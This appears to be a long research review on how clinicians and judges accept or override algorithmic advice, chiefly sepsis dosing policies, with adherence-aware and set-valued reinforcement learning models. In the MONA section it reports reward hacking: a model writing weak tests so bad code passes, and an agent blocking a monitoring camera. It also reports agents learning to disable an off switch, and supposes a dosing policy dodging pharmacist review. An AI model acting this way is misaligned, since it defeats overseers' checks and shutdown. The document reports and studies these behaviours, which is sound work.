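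Five matches out of eight is too little data to estimate an acceptance rate, and the man's four matches amount to the same choice made four times. A simple log of the woman's case would show three refusals and one acceptance, but her doctor may have been moving towards the recommended dose more slowly, which is a form of negotiation. For a series of linked decisions, a log should therefore also record the dose and the doctor's plan for the next visit.

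The pilot also revealed a kind of rejection that an override log would not record. CURATE.AI needs at least three results at different doses before it can advise on a patient, and for most patients it never had enough data to recommend anything, so doctors had nothing to override. Most patients in the pilot were stable and had little need for a change, but Sumner and colleagues also thought that doctors were reluctant to adjust established doses more often than usual.

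### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these medical studies tested AI Consult, a large language model tool that reads a patient's record during a consultation and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi, first offered it as a button that clinicians could press. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the responses, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. But clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar, and the researchers warned that overconfidence could lead them to use it too little. The ratings could not reveal this underuse because they covered only advice that clinicians had requested.

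Penda then changed the tool to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes this version as a safety net that marks its comments green, yellow or red and interrupts only when needed. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the background version (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. They could accept, change or ignore the advice, and nobody rewarded or penalised them for using it. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

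Patients did not measurably benefit in the short term. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many primary care patients have conditions that get better with little treatment, so even much better decisions may barely change the results. For the same reason, a clinic can't wait for patient outcomes to show which refusals were bad.

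The trial's experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent.

| What the clinician did after a red alert | Cases |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it in part | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions clinically unjustified. Even if all 195 full acceptances were unjustified, so were at least 521 of the 805 decisions that departed from the advice, or 65 per cent. So the main problem after red alerts was that clinicians rejected advice, often only part of it, without clinical justification. In some of these cases the clinician may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient being unable to afford a drug.

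Lack of time may have contributed. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so clinicians generally had to fit the alerts into the time they already used. Agweyu and colleagues analysed each consultation separately, and we cannot tell from their results how clinicians would treat advice that depends on what they do at the next visit.

### Judges who override risk scores

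Courts have a longer record of overrides, mostly in single decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial of a pretrial risk tool followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. It also describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. The judges who did worse were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address. An address is a poor guide to whether someone will misbehave before trial, so overrides based on it are unlikely to improve outcomes. An average over all the judges would have hidden both this habit and the group that beat the algorithm.

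Some unrelated overrides are also unfair. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates that judges in Virginia were more likely to detain Black defendants, regardless of what the risk tool recommended or how likely the defendants were to fail to appear or to offend. The tool's recommendations had a similar but smaller bias, so making the judges follow them would not have removed the problem.

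An override can also look unrelated to the outcome because the judge is pursuing another aim. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses Stevenson and Doleac's analysis of sentencing in Virginia. Judges there changed their sentences when they first received risk scores, then came to rely on the scores less. Following the scores strictly would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's, because judges considered age as well as the risk of reoffending. Someone who believes that young people are less to blame will think many of the judges' departures from the scores were right, but a reviewer who assessed them only by later crimes would count them as mistakes. Reviewers who counted only survival would likewise fault a sepsis doctor who refused a dose to spare a patient disability.

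Outcome data are also incomplete in both settings, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court or how a patient would have done on the refused dose. Doctors may also override more often for their sickest patients, which would make overrides look harmful even when they help. The clearest test is to give people some advice known to be wrong, as Festor and colleagues did in their simulated ward.

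### What refusing costs the person who refuses

A doctor can have time, information, skill and an alternative, and still follow advice she thinks is wrong. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If he overrides the tool, he has to reassure the patient, and document and justify his decision not to take a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient has been harmed and he may be liable for the delay.

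McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this pressure mathematically. They assume that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against the algorithm's advice. The extra harm may come from audits, lawsuits and public criticism, or from her own feelings, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure losses relative to the recommendation.

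We can apply a simplified version to the sepsis dose, using invented numbers. The doctor believes the recommended dose carries a 12 per cent risk of serious harm. If she overrides the advice and harm follows, the consequences for her are 1.5 times as bad as if the same harm had occurred after she followed it. Let 1 represent the consequences for her of harm after following the advice, and let p be the risk of serious harm from the dose she prefers.

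- If she follows the advice, her expected cost is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12.
- If she overrides it, her expected cost is p × 1.5.

Overriding is in her interest only if 1.5p is less than 0.12 (p below 8 per cent), but the patient is better off with her dose whenever p is below 12 per cent. If her dose carries a 10 per cent risk, she protects herself by giving the recommended dose, which carries a 12 per cent risk. Over 1,000 such decisions, 20 more patients would be harmed.

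Paperwork makes this worse, because she has to do it even when she is right. If the burden of the forms is equivalent to 0.01, overriding is worthwhile for her only when 1.5p + 0.01 is less than 0.12, so the limit falls to about 7.3 per cent.

In the original model, the person chooses between a safe option and a risky one. A judge, for example, can jail a defendant or release him. Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, *b* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear, and *d* the extra cost to the judge if she released him against advice. The highest risk at which she will release a defendant is:

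- a ÷ (a + b) without the extra cost
- a ÷ (a + b + d) if the algorithm recommended jail

With a = 1, b = 4 and d = 2, the limit falls from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. The advice may also change her estimate of the risk, which is its legitimate purpose. The harm comes from the lower limit, because she now jails people she considers safe enough to release.

The penalty is often lopsided. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless person may escape scrutiny, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released. They also show that the extra penalty matters most when mistakes are likely whatever the decision-maker does. Sepsis dosing is that kind of decision, since patients often die even on good treatment. In extreme cases, McLaughlin and Spiess show that any recommendation is worse than none. Their model assumes the size of the penalty, but they cite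 Albright's finding that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

### Recording one's own view first

A hospital can monitor doctors better if they write down their own doses before seeing the software's, but there is much less evidence that this improves their decisions. AI Consult also commented on what clinicians had already entered, but the Kenyan trial compared it with no advice, so the trial did not test the order of the steps.

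Writing a dose down also does nothing to reduce the penalty for overriding, and it may create a new penalty for switching. If a doctor writes down the right dose and then changes to a wrong one, the record shows that her first answer was correct. To avoid that risk, she may keep her first answer even when the recommendation is better, which would replace automation bias with unwarranted rejection. A hospital that adopts the practice should watch for both errors.

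### Withholding some of the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm give no recommendation when it is least sure of the right choice. In those cases a recommendation would add little information, yet the person would face a penalty for departing from it to use her own. They prove that if she faces no penalty when there is no recommendation, some rule for withholding recommendations always does at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone.

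Their later experiment tested several kinds of advice on 1,083 people recruited online, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Engineering applicants were always good, so participants needed no help with them, but sales and communications applicants were much harder to judge.

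| Advice | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's own best choice for every applicant | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, withheld for some personality types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Advice for every applicant, designed for sales and communications jobs | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, withheld for some personality types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Withholding some of the ordinary advice helped, but the best result came from an algorithm that always gave advice and was designed for cases where people were unsure. Its lead over the version that withheld some advice was too small to be statistically reliable. People overrode it more often than they overrode the ordinary advice and still did better, mostly because they rightly ignored it when hiring engineers. A manager who treated overrides as a fault would have preferred the ordinary advice, despite its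 worse results.

The experiment can't show whether silence reduces the fear of blame, because participants earned the same bonus for a correct decision whether or not they followed the advice. They also made separate decisions with no later steps. On a ward, silence is also risky because a busy doctor may take an empty box to mean that nothing needs changing. The screen should show her that the software has no recommendation, and why.

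### Protecting people who override

The most direct remedy is to reduce the penalty. A hospital can ask for an equally short reason whether a doctor accepts or refuses, review harmful outcomes the same way in both cases, and avoid setting acceptance targets. In the sepsis example, cutting the extra penalty from 50 to 10 per cent would raise the doctor's limit from 8 to about 10.9 per cent and remove most of the gap between her interest and the patient's. Some of the penalty would remain because the hospital can't promise how a court or jury will treat her.

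The studies described here did not test protected overrides, and the Kenyan trial suggests we shouldn't expect too much from them. Clinicians in that trial faced no special penalty from it for ignoring a red alert, yet most of their departures from the advice were unjustified. Protection removes one reason for following bad advice, but doctors still need the time and knowledge to recognise that the advice is bad. Protection should therefore cover a doctor who examined the patient and gave a reason that fits the facts, even if she turns out to be wrong. A doctor who refuses from habit, like the judges who jailed people over their addresses, needs to see her own results and get more training.

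## Following a series of recommendations in part or in full

A doctor who can refuse any single dose the software recommends can accept the one at eight o'clock and refuse the one at noon. Each choice may look sensible by itself, but together they can leave the patient worse off than if the doctor had ignored the software all day, because the eight o'clock dose was the best one only if the noon dose followed it.

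### A first step that depends on the second

Suppose a patient needs treatment in two steps, and we know the chances of survival exactly.

| First step | If the recommended second step follows | If usual practice follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 85% |

The policy recommends A because 95 per cent is the highest survival chance available. If the doctor takes the recommended second step with probability p, A gives a survival chance of 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p), or 0.60 + 0.35p. This equals B's 85 per cent when p is 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or about 71 per cent. If p is lower, B is the better advice. For a doctor with a 50 per cent chance of taking the second step, A gives a survival chance of 77.5 per cent.

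A doctor also loses more by giving A and then refusing the second step (35 percentage points) than by refusing A and giving B (10 points). Any doubts she has about the second treatment are therefore worth settling before she starts the first.

An acceptance rate does not show which of these is happening. Suppose usual practice starts with B, and doctors on four wards each follow half of the recommendations.

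| How the doctors follow half the advice | Survival |
|---|---|
| Half of them follow both steps and half follow neither | 90% |
| All of them follow only the second step | 85% |
| All of them follow each step with a 50 per cent chance | 81% |
| All of them follow only the first step | 60% |

A hospital that wants to know whether partial following is harming patients has to look at consecutive decisions about the same patient.

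### A model of partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, turn this problem into a general model. They call the person's existing habits the *baseline policy*, π_base, and the algorithm's recommendations π_alg. The *adherence level* θ is a number between 0 and 1. What happens in practice is a mixture of the two, the *effective policy*:

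π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

At each step the person follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually would. In the two-step example, with B as the usual first step, the probability of survival is 0.85 − 0.25θ + 0.35θ². Survival is 85 per cent when nobody follows the advice, falls to about 80.5 per cent when θ is 0.36, and returns to 85 per cent only when θ reaches 0.71.

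The best advice for a given adherence level comes from a small change to the usual equations. Let V(s) be the total reward expected from state s onward. Then

V(s) = θ × [highest Q(s, a) over all actions a] + (1 − θ) × Q(s, π_base(s))

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

The algorithm still recommends the action with the highest Q, but V now includes the later steps at which the person does not follow the recommendation. The calculation is no harder than before, because it amounts to solving an ordinary problem in which every action leads to its usual results with weight θ and to the baseline's results with weight 1 − θ.

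The model does not include people's reasons for deviating. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that it gives the right advice if people deviate at random and independently at each step, and also if they deviate in the most damaging way possible while still following at least a share θ of the advice. They leave open what happens when random deviations at different steps are linked, for example if a doctor who accepted the dose at eight were more likely to accept the one at noon. The wards in the table suggest how much such links could matter.

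### When ignoring adherence does harm

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a five-state example in which the algorithm recommends a detour that earns a small bonus. The person rarely takes it, and her usual next move from there leads to a permanent loss. With a discount factor of 0.5, recommending the detour gives worse results than usual practice at every adherence level above zero and up to 95 per cent. They also prove that for any adherence level between 0 and 100 per cent, there are problems with arbitrarily large losses. That proof relies on losses that continue indefinitely. The AI Clinician's rewards are plus or minus 100, so no patient's result could change by more than 200 points, which is the difference between life and death.

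Following only some of the recommendations can also help. When the researchers changed the rewards so that the person's usual move at the end of the detour was better than the algorithm's, following the algorithm between 5 and 100 per cent of the time did better than either the algorithm or the person alone. Partial adherence cannot beat an algorithm whose policy is already the best for the problem as modelled. A doctor can improve on such a policy only where the model is wrong or incomplete, as it is for a patient who is visibly swollen with fluid.

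If developers take adherence into account, the advice never does worse than usual practice, because the algorithm can always recommend usual practice. Results also never get worse as adherence rises. Both guarantees assume that the developers have the right transition probabilities and know what people usually do. They don't need to know the adherence level θ exactly. If they know only its range, planning for the lowest value gives the best worst-case result.

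Adherence makes no difference to the best recommendation in three cases:

- **People follow nearly all the advice.** Every problem has a threshold below 100 per cent above which the ordinary policy is still the best advice. In the two-step example it is about 71 per cent.
- **Actions do not affect which situation comes next.** If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, ignoring the advice for one does not change the best advice for the next.
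- **Usual practice already gets the best possible result from that state.** The algorithm can then recommend what the person would have done anyway.

In one of two simulated problems, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered a machine that wears out. When the operator's habit was never to repair it, advice designed without accounting for adherence earned up to 13.34 per cent less than adherence-aware advice, but the difference disappeared once adherence reached 88 per cent. When the operator's habits at least got the machine out of its worst states, the largest difference was 4.01 per cent.

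The other problem was a simplified model of drug dosing, with five levels of illness, plus death. While the patient was alive, each step earned 20 points for a low dose, 15 for a medium one and 10 for a high one, so the policy had to balance survival against the invasiveness of treatment. It recommended low doses at the two mildest levels of illness and high doses at the other three.

| Usual practice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence | Adherence at which the loss disappears |
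|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Always a high dose | Close to 0 | 20% |

The same policy was nearly harmless on one imaginary ward and noticeably harmful on another because the doctors did different things when they ignored it. A hospital should therefore find out how often its doctors accept advice and what they usually do when they don't. The percentages measure points lost in a stylised model, so they do not predict deaths.

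Low adherence is common outside simulations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71 per cent of the time. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who changed the box sizes recommended to workers in Alibaba's warehouses for orders where an override was likely. Overrides fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. This suggests that adjusting advice to its recipients can work, although packing one box has little effect on the next.

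### Advice adjusted to what people will do

Adherence is hard to measure because when a recommendation matches what the doctor would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether she followed it. She may also follow recommendations less often for her sickest patients, or when the recommended dose is far from her usual one.

Later models allow for more of this. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) gives each action in each state its own probability of acceptance, and lets the machine withhold advice except in critical states. For one-off decisions, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates whether a person will accept a contrary recommendation, based on her confidence and the machine's.

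Both models treat advice as either accepted or rejected, whereas doctors often give a dose between the one they intended and the one recommended. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) instead assigns a probability to every action the person might take, given the advice and the situation. That would cover a doctor who intended 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 25 and gave 60. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) deals with adherence that changes over time. Its system prompts construction workers to rest or drink water. Workers who trust it more are more likely to comply, so the system controls how much a worker's health must decline before it sends a prompt, and how often it sends one.

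Adjusting the advice for expected adherence can leave the person with final authority unaware of a better option. Suppose 60 per cent of the doctors on a ward would take the second step after A. Average survival is then 81 per cent with A and 85 per cent with B, so an adherence-aware system recommends B to everyone. For patients whose doctors would have followed through, survival is 10 percentage points lower than it would have been with A and the second step, and those doctors are not shown that better pair of treatments.

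The alternative is to show doctors all three survival figures: 95 per cent for A with the recommended second step, 60 per cent for A without it, and 85 per cent for B. If each doctor then chose correctly, survival would be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91 per cent. To choose correctly, she has to know what will happen at the second step, and a colleague may be on duty by then. She should choose A only if she will still be there to finish the treatment or the colleague has agreed to the plan.

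### Offering several acceptable doses

Developers can also design recommendations that leave the user some choice. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) propose a *set-valued policy*, which lists several nearly equivalent actions in each state for the doctor to choose from. The doctor can then consider side effects or the patient's wishes, which a reward based on survival leaves out.

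Building such a list from every action whose value is within, say, 5 per cent of the best can lead to large losses over a series of decisions, because those values assume that the doctor will choose the best action at every later step. If she could lose 5 per cent at each of 18 steps, she could end with only 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 per cent, of the best possible value.

Tang and colleagues therefore value each action by assuming that the doctor will later make the worst choice the lists allow. An action goes on the list only if

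Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

Here Q is this worst-case value, V* is the best value achievable from the state, and ζ is the share of value the designers are willing to give up. A doctor who always chooses from the lists therefore keeps at least 1 − ζ of the best value, whichever actions she picks. The researchers proved that such lists exist if no reward is negative and no state can occur twice in a series. Sepsis meets neither condition, because death has a reward of −100 and patients can return to an earlier state. Including the time in the description of each state would prevent states from repeating.

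A test of the method used records of 20,940 patients with sepsis and a design close to the AI Clinician's, but with larger bands for fluid. With ζ at 5 per cent, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. Healthier states had more options on average than sicker ones, so doctors would generally have less choice when treating sicker patients. The estimated value of the set-valued policy was 84.3 or 89.7, depending on the estimation method, compared with 91.6 or 92.2 for the single best actions.

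The lists could mislead a doctor in two ways. The acceptable doses were not always next to each other, so a dose between two listed ones might not be on the list. In some states, very high doses of both treatments counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the choice made little difference. A doctor should not conclude that very high doses and no treatment are interchangeable for her own patient.

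The guarantee also holds only if the doctor chooses from the list at every step. In the two-step example, a margin of 15 per cent would put both A and B on the first list, because both can give at least 80.75 per cent. But usual practice after A gives 60 per cent, so it would not be on the second list. The guarantee would therefore not cover a doctor who chose A and then returned to her usual practice.

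Some systems require people to choose from the list. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes one in which an AI system removes some actions and the person must choose from the rest. This prevents the doctor from choosing an action outside the list, but it also takes away her final authority over the actions the system removes.

### Moves that a weaker partner can follow

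Partial following is a familiar problem for chess players, who often copy a move from a strong program and then find that they cannot continue from the resulting position. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs that choose moves a weaker partner can follow up.

In the main test, a strong chess program and a weak one played on the same side. A coin toss before each move decided which program made it, and the two could not communicate. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates human players at about the 20th percentile on an online chess site. The opposing side paired another copy of Maia with Leela, one of the strongest chess programs.

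The best of the new programs looked two moves ahead and averaged over who might make each move. Its side took about 66 per cent of the available points, counting a draw as half a win. The same program took only 14 per cent when it played Leela at ordinary chess without partners, so Leela was the worse partner despite being the better player. Weakness alone did not make a program a good partner either, because Maia did badly when it took the strong program's place.

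This is good evidence that advice can be excellent for an expert who will finish the task and poor for someone else. It is weaker evidence about human partners, because Maia is a program and the researchers could predict its play. Some of the new programs' advantage also came from leading the weak player on the other side into mistakes, and treating a patient involves no opponent.

The test would be easy to adapt. Developers could simulate treating a patient under the policy, switch to usual practice at a random step and see how the patient does. If the policy often leaves patients in states that usual practice handles badly, it is risky on a ward where doctors will follow only some of its advice.

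### Training on steps that people can approve in advance

Changing how the algorithm learns can also make each step easier to judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes such a method for future AI systems whose plans people may not understand. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not have wanted.

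MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, leaves the later rewards out of an action's value and uses an overseer's judgement instead:

score(s, a) = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The system can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer can understand why each step is useful.

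In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests so simple that bad programs passed them. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, an agent in a grid game was supposed to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training led it to block the camera monitoring the hole and push in a second box. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original team's data, that agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of games, while agents trained with MONA never cheated.

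Whether MONA protects a doctor who follows only part of the advice depends on what the overseer assumes about later steps. If she judges A and B by how the patient would do if she continued the treatment in her own way, she will score A at 60 and B at 85. If she assumes that the doctor will follow the system's later advice, and she understands why the second step works, she will score A at 95. Farquhar and colleagues describe both kinds of approval. They consider the first to be one of the safest but also the most restrictive, and expect the second to be the right choice in many cases.

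MONA gives up good strategies that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in a game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Similarly, a doctor who believes in giving sepsis patients generous fluids would not approve a policy that gives less, even if the policy were right. Designers can let some later rewards count, which tends to improve performance but makes cheating more likely. MONA also does not prevent a single bad step that the overseer mistakenly approves. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

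Good approval may also be hard to provide. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a program that had learned to predict which behaviour was wanted. In his best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of games, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. His training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, which may explain much of the failure.

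| Design | How a person can depart from the best policy | What the developers need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence-aware advice | By returning to usual practice at some steps | A record of usual practice and how often people follow advice | People who would follow every step get weaker advice |
| Set-valued advice | By choosing any listed action | Worst-case values for combinations of listed actions | A small loss of value, and no protection outside the list |
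| Advice for a weaker partner | By taking over at any step | A good model of how the partner acts | Worse results when an expert could have finished the job |
| MONA | By rejecting a step she can judge, if approval did not assume the system's later advice | An overseer who can forecast how useful each step is | Good strategies that nobody foresaw |

For sepsis doses, set-valued advice is the best starting point, because doctors already disagree within a range of reasonable doses and the method calculates how much a choice within that range could worsen the outcome. The evidence for starting there is thin, because Tang and colleagues used past records and the chess and MONA experiments involved no human partners.

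### Leaving a policy and coming back to it

A policy can still be useful after the doctor refuses one recommendation, because it will have a recommendation for whatever state the patient is in at noon. But the doctor has to make up for what the state leaves out. The procedure below does this for the sepsis example. It is based on how such policies work and would need testing on a ward.

1. **Before accepting a dose, look at the next step.** The screen should show the treatment the policy expects to recommend next. A doctor who would refuse it should compare today's doses under her own plan.
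2. **On leaving, write down the plan.** Otherwise the doctor on the next shift may undo it by accident.
3. **Before returning, update the inputs.** Staff should enter the doses that the pumps actually delivered, fresh readings, and corrections to any faulty result.
4. **Check whether the reason for leaving still applies.** If the doctor raised the patient's blood pressure on purpose because of a bleed around the brain, the policy will keep recommending doses for an ordinary patient. She should stay off it until that target no longer applies.
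5. **Start again from the present state.** She should treat the policy's recommendation as the first of a new series. The plan that went with the eight o'clock advice has lapsed.

For some treatments, such as diuretics, the software receives data only on their effects. If a doctor gives a diuretic, the patient will pass more urine, and the software could then group the patient with those whose kidneys are recovering and recommend a dose that suits them. Whenever a patient has had a treatment that the policy cannot represent, the doctor should rely on their own judgement until its effects have worn off.

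If the doctor changes treatment at ten, the four-hour summary at noon mixes two hours under the old doses with two under the new ones. A hospital could tell doctors to wait for a full four-hour period under the current treatment before relying on the policy again. A departure may also take the patient into a state that few earlier patients reached, where the policy's values are least reliable. The screen should show how many past cases each recommendation is based on, so the doctor can see when this has happened.

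### How a learning policy may respond to overrides

Overruling a policy can change it only if developers keep retraining it on new records, and how it changes depends on the learning method. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four learning methods in simulations where the action carried out could differ from the one the agent chose.

Two of the methods, *Q-learning* and *Virtual Sarsa*, learn as if nobody will ever intervene. Q-learning values each action assuming that the best available action will follow it. In the two-step example, it would keep valuing A at 95 per cent, however often doctors refused the second step. A third method, *Empirical Sarsa*, uses the action people actually take next, so its value for A would settle at 0.60 + 0.35p. The fourth, *evolution strategies*, tests whole policies and keeps those that earn the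 most reward, so it accounts for interventions at every step.

It is not obvious that a dosing policy should take account of what doctors really do, because training an agent to account for future changes to its actions can help or harm. In one simulation, a supervisor could stop the agent with an off switch. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which account for such changes, learned to disable the switch, while those trained with two other methods left it alone. In another simulation, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies sensibly avoided the whisky, and the others drank it.

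The same could happen with doses. A policy that learns from overrides might help patients by recommending B on a ward where doctors rarely take the second step. It might also learn to recommend doses just below the level at which a pharmacist reviews them, if reviews tended to lower its reward. This behaviour could appear without anyone designing it.

Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes get the good response without the bad one by choosing which interventions the method treats as part of the environment. For a dosing policy, developers could treat steps missed because of shift changes or drug shortages as part of the environment that the policy plans around, and doctors' clinical refusals as interventions that it must not learn to avoid. This depends on the reasons doctors record when they refuse. The hospital should ask the supplier which learning method it uses,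 keep the policy fixed between approved versions, and compare the old and new recommendations in the states where doctors override most often.

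## Examining the evidence behind a policy before relying on it

A hospital can fix the version of a dosing policy and log every override, but the policy may still recommend harmful doses. For a new drug, the hospital would look for a randomised trial, but learned treatment policies seldom have one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that had learned policies from past records. Only three tested the policy prospectively on patients, for type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. Two more used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

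Whoever approves a sepsis policy will therefore be judging a study of old records. The questions to put to the supplier are these:

1. What does the policy see?
2. What did its designers reward?
3. Which actions can it recommend, and at what intervals?
4. Whose records did it learn from?
5. How did the researchers estimate its benefit?

The order matters, because even a careful estimate of benefit is worth little if the state leaves out the fact that decided who survived.

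### What the policy sees and what its designers reward

The state should contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that no statistical test can confirm that it does. The hospital has to ask its own intensive care doctors to review the list of variables and say what is missing.

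Designers can also start from a good list and summarise it badly. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the readings of sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy from them. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The new policies agreed with the original on just 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Most of the recommendations therefore depended on the random starting point. A supplier should rebuild its policy several times and report how often the recommended dose changes.

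The reward needs the same attention, starting with how it defines survival. Gottesman and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days of admission, and 21 per cent of their patients died. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used the same hospital database but rewarded survival to discharge or to the end of a record of at most 80 hours, and 5.9 per cent of their patients died. The two studies also selected patients differently, but a policy could score well on Sun and Tang's measure even if many patients died within 90 days.

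Small rewards can distort a policy too. The 2025 vasopressin study, OVISS, subtracted 20 points for a death and added one each time the patient's dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, came down, so before discounting, 20 dose reductions cancel out a death. *ABC'S of AI* warns that such repeated rewards can add up to outweigh the outcome that matters, and notes that the researchers had not calibrated the point values against data.

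### Its options and the records behind them

A policy can overuse a treatment because its designers gave it no other. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy to decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options. The AI Clinician can recommend only fluids and vasopressors, which might partly explain its tendency to recommend vasopressors.

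Checking the records behind a policy matters most where they contain few examples. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes no clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so the algorithm had many examples of death after treatment and little evidence that minimal treatment was worse.

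The age and source of the data matter as well. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from one hospital's records, the latest of them from 2012. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their later guidelines that a policy may fail at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment have shifted. For each recommendation, the supplier should be able to say how many patients in the same clinical state received that treatment, and when.

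### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

The supplier wants to know how patients would do if doctors followed the policy, but its records are of patients whose doctors followed their own judgement. *Off-policy evaluation* uses those records to estimate how patients would do under the policy. Many of its methods use *importance weighting*, which gives a patient's history more weight the more it resembles what the policy would have produced.

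For one patient's history, the weight is

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) ÷ π_b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

with one fraction for every step. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy would choose action a in state s, and π_b(a | s) is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the rewards R over all N patients:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

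A policy like the AI Clinician recommends one action in each state, so the numerator of each fraction is 1 if the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore removes the patient from the calculation.

Suppose there are 10,000 patient histories of ten steps each, and at each step the doctors chose the policy's action half the time. The chance that a history matches the policy at all ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Only about 10 of the 10,000 histories can then be used, and each counts 1,024 times. The table shows how many histories would match at other rates of agreement, and over 18 steps, the length of a three-day course of sepsis treatment.

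| How often doctors chose the policy's action | Matching histories, 10 steps | Matching histories, 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 180 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,501 |

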